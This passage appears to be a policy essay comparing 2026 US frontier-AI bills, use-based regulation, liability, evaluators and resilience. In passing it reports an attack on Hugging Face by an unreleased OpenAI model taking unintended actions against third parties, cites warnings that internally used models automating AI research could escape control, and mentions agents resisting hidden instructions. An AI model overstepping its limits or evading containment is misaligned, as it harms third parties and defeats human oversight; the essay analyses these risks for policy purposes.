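FRONTIER's July version defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A biased hiring tool would not qualify, nor would a chatbot that contributed to a thousand suicides over a year, since each suicide is a separate incident. The state laws also have the single-incident requirement, but FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left it out.

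Under the July version, evaluators also judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. Read literally, the test lets the model pass even without a $100 million safeguard that would halve the risk and so reduce the expected loss by $5 billion. A better test would be whether the developer had taken every precaution worth its cost.

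Another clause, which Trahan later revised, would have stopped states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models but left them free to regulate how businesses and people use AI. This division has some logic, since a model is the same in every state while employers and schools are local. But the clause would have ended California's experiment before anyone knew the results.

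Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, three months apart.

### The argument for regulating uses

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), two researchers at New York University, argue in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* that governments should regulate what people use models for rather than the models themselves, because nobody can guarantee how a model will behave.

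Dhar and Sedoc base this partly on DBOT, a system they built to value companies in the style of their colleague Aswath Damodaran. If Damodaran values a company twice in a day without new information, he gives the same answer, but DBOT's answers vary. About two-thirds of them fall within 7% of the average. If the variation follows a bell curve, about one answer in twenty is more than 14% from the average. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to reduce this variation but could not eliminate it. New models can also change DBOT's output unexpectedly. After OpenAI made a model less sycophantic, DBOT's assessments of financial markets became more pessimistic.

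Whether such variation matters depends on the use. An architect may welcome five different designs for a house, but a patient with depression should not get five different recommendations. Dhar and Sedoc therefore want regulators to set expectations for each use. A financial adviser might have to disclose how much its answers vary, and an AI companion might have to check users' ages and detect when they are at risk. They cite finance as a precedent, since banks created compliance departments after fines and new laws from the 1990s onward.

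This approach suits the hiring tool, because a regulator can specify what fair treatment of applicants means but would struggle to define a fair general-purpose model. Measuring variation would not show whether the tool is fair, though, because a tool that rejects every mother is consistent.

Finance is also a mixed precedent. Regulators supervise how banks treat customers, but they also license banks and require them to hold capital before anything goes wrong. Much of the MONITOR Act resembles financial regulation.

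### Harm that comes before or outside a regulated use

A rule that takes effect only when someone misuses a model may come too late. A bank can repay customers it has cheated, but no fine can recall a set of published weights or a virus that has begun to spread. Regulators can inspect dangerous uses in advance, as they do with aircraft, but they have to know who the users are.

Rules on uses work best on organisations that want to obey the law, and these cause only some of the harm. A supermarket chain has an address and a legal department, but a thief with a stolen account, or with an open-weight model on a private computer, has no reason to register as a user of high-risk AI. Rules on models reach a few large developers that regulators can find, though not the people who modify a model after downloading it.

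A model can also be dangerous before it has any customers. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, warns that a company may give its newest system privileged access and have it automate AI research, which could lead to a loss of control.

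The attack on Hugging Face came from inside a laboratory. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of it, so a law triggered by release would not have applied. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for new language on containing models in the bill after the attack. The July version of FRONTIER already allowed emergency orders against internal use, and SAFE would have government evaluators test a model before its developer used it internally. MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval only before release.

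Toh's point counts against laws that apply only once a model is released, but less against regulating uses in general. Testing an agent's hacking skills is also a use, and a law could require that it be done on a sealed network with human monitoring, though inspectors would still need access to the test site.

### What competition does to rules

If competition is a basic cause of AI harm in Lieberson's sense, it should weaken rules on models and rules on uses alike. The rules on models have some gaps. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 0.7 × 10²⁶ next year, below the threshold in both SB 53 and FRONTIER. The July summary of FRONTIER mentions a regulator's power to raise the threshold but no power to lower it. A company can also publish a framework too vague to restrain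 it. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces.

Rules on uses have similar loopholes. For example, a rule might require a person to oversee any tool that ranks job applicants. If 1,000 people apply to a supermarket and a manager spends five minutes on each application, the review takes 83 hours. At a rival supermarket, a manager who reviews only the tool's top 50 applicants needs about four hours. Both supermarkets could tell an inspector that a person oversees the tool.

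Companies can also try to change the law. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and says it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. Hashim concludes that business interests seem to have won. The draft does not prove that motive, since a company might sincerely prefer a narrower law, but Anthropic has long presented itself as the developer most willing to accept tough rules.

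Competition can strengthen safety measures that protect the customer. A bank that buys an agent wants one that resists hidden instructions, so developers can win customers by improving that resistance. The bank gains much less from a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses, because that mostly protects strangers. If safety is left to the market, I expect the measures that protect strangers to weaken most, whether or not developers build them into the weights.

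A law that binds every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least within one country. But the evidence that competition causes AI accidents consists mostly of individual cases, such as Uber's engineers switching off the emergency brake. Nobody has compared otherwise similar developers under more and less competitive pressure.

### Who pays, and who checks

Liability addresses incentives directly. If developers have to pay for the harm their models cause, they have a reason to prevent it by whichever method is cheapest, and lawmakers do not have to choose between retraining and a classifier. The saving to a company from a safeguard is roughly:

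saving = fall in the chance of harm × damages the company could pay × chance that a court makes it pay

The table uses invented figures and assumes that victims win half of their cases.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Most the company could pay | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Fall in yearly chance, thanks to the safeguard | 2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
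| Value of the safeguard to society | $20 million a year | $1 billion a year |
| Value of the safeguard to the company | $10 million a year | $50 million a year |

The company would gain half the safeguard's value in the first case and a twentieth in the second. Liability is therefore better at preventing accidents that a company could survive than catastrophes that would bankrupt it. Preventing catastrophes requires rules that apply beforehand, which supports the emphasis on models in SB 53 and the three bills.

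SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face, but it fits a phishing email less well, because the model did what its user wanted. A separate House draft from October would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. With the hiring tool, the developer, the software company and the supermarket could each blame the other two, and a court might have to divide responsibility among them.

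The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for testing models before release and finds that it relies on liability to give its other obligations consequences. But the proposal states liability only as a single principle, without a workable standard. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that following federal rules should not make a developer immune from lawsuits.

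Outside evaluators could discover problems before anyone has to sue. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff, MONITOR's sponsor, says he wants the law to require independent monitors inside every AI company. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

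People disagree about who the evaluators should be. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the government would license private evaluators, and each of the largest developers would retain one. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, quoted in Capitol Releases, says a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But a developer that chooses its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one. The bill would have a congressional watchdog report every year on whether evaluators remained independent, which could reveal the problem without solving it.

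ARI wants the government to keep the final authority. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, called for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading laboratories. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

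Government evaluators can come under political pressure. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that a clearance is worthless to the public if it depends on a company's relationship with the White House, a suspicion raised by June's export-control order against Anthropic. FRONTIER has a more careful procedure, under which emergency orders would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the government renewed them based on new findings, and developers could challenge them in court.

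None of these designs has a track record. Evaluators have found faults in models, but no study shows whether an evaluator with the power to block a release prevents more harm than one who can only publish a report.

### Buying time and using it

Some critics of the AI industry want to slow the improvement of AI itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first bill to address this directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would, in effect, let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

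A slower pace would help mainly by giving defenders time. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive in 12 months and hospitals need 18 months to prepare for it, leaving them exposed for six months. A three-month delay halves that exposure if the hospitals keep preparing and no other developer reaches the ability first. If a foreign competitor reaches it in month 13, the delay gains only one month.

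Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to making it the main defence. They chart views about AI on two questions: how transformative the technology is, and how much people and organisations limit its effects. Many AI chief executives expect superintelligence to overcome those limits, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others want AI to fit existing institutions, which they resist changing. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously both AI's transformative potential and the limits on its effects.

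Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they would ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure nearly everything ignores the trials, and a sceptic may mention them without asking how to improve them.

They favour a broad set of safety defences, of which alignment is only one. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think it can be enough to train a few models well or keep them from spreading. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument about phishing concerned inboxes, and this extends it to institutions.

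Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. If a water company can still run its pumps by hand, a failed model will do less damage, whether the cause was an attacker, a bad update or the model's own disposition, and the company doesn't have to predict which it will be.

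The main weakness of this approach is that it may be too slow. Kapoor and colleagues believe that human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, but the same slowness limits how fast a water company can retrain its staff. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, attackers may benefit before the company does. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of rapid self-improvement seriously and have begun to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote, but Kapoor and colleagues expect models to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the tests.

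Evidence that resilience measures reduce harm from AI is as thin as the evidence for the laws, as Bengio and colleagues found. Some of these measures would be worth their cost anyway, since offline backups also help after a fire. But a small clinic may need a grant to buy them, and Hashim and colleagues mention no money for that in their comparison of the three bills.
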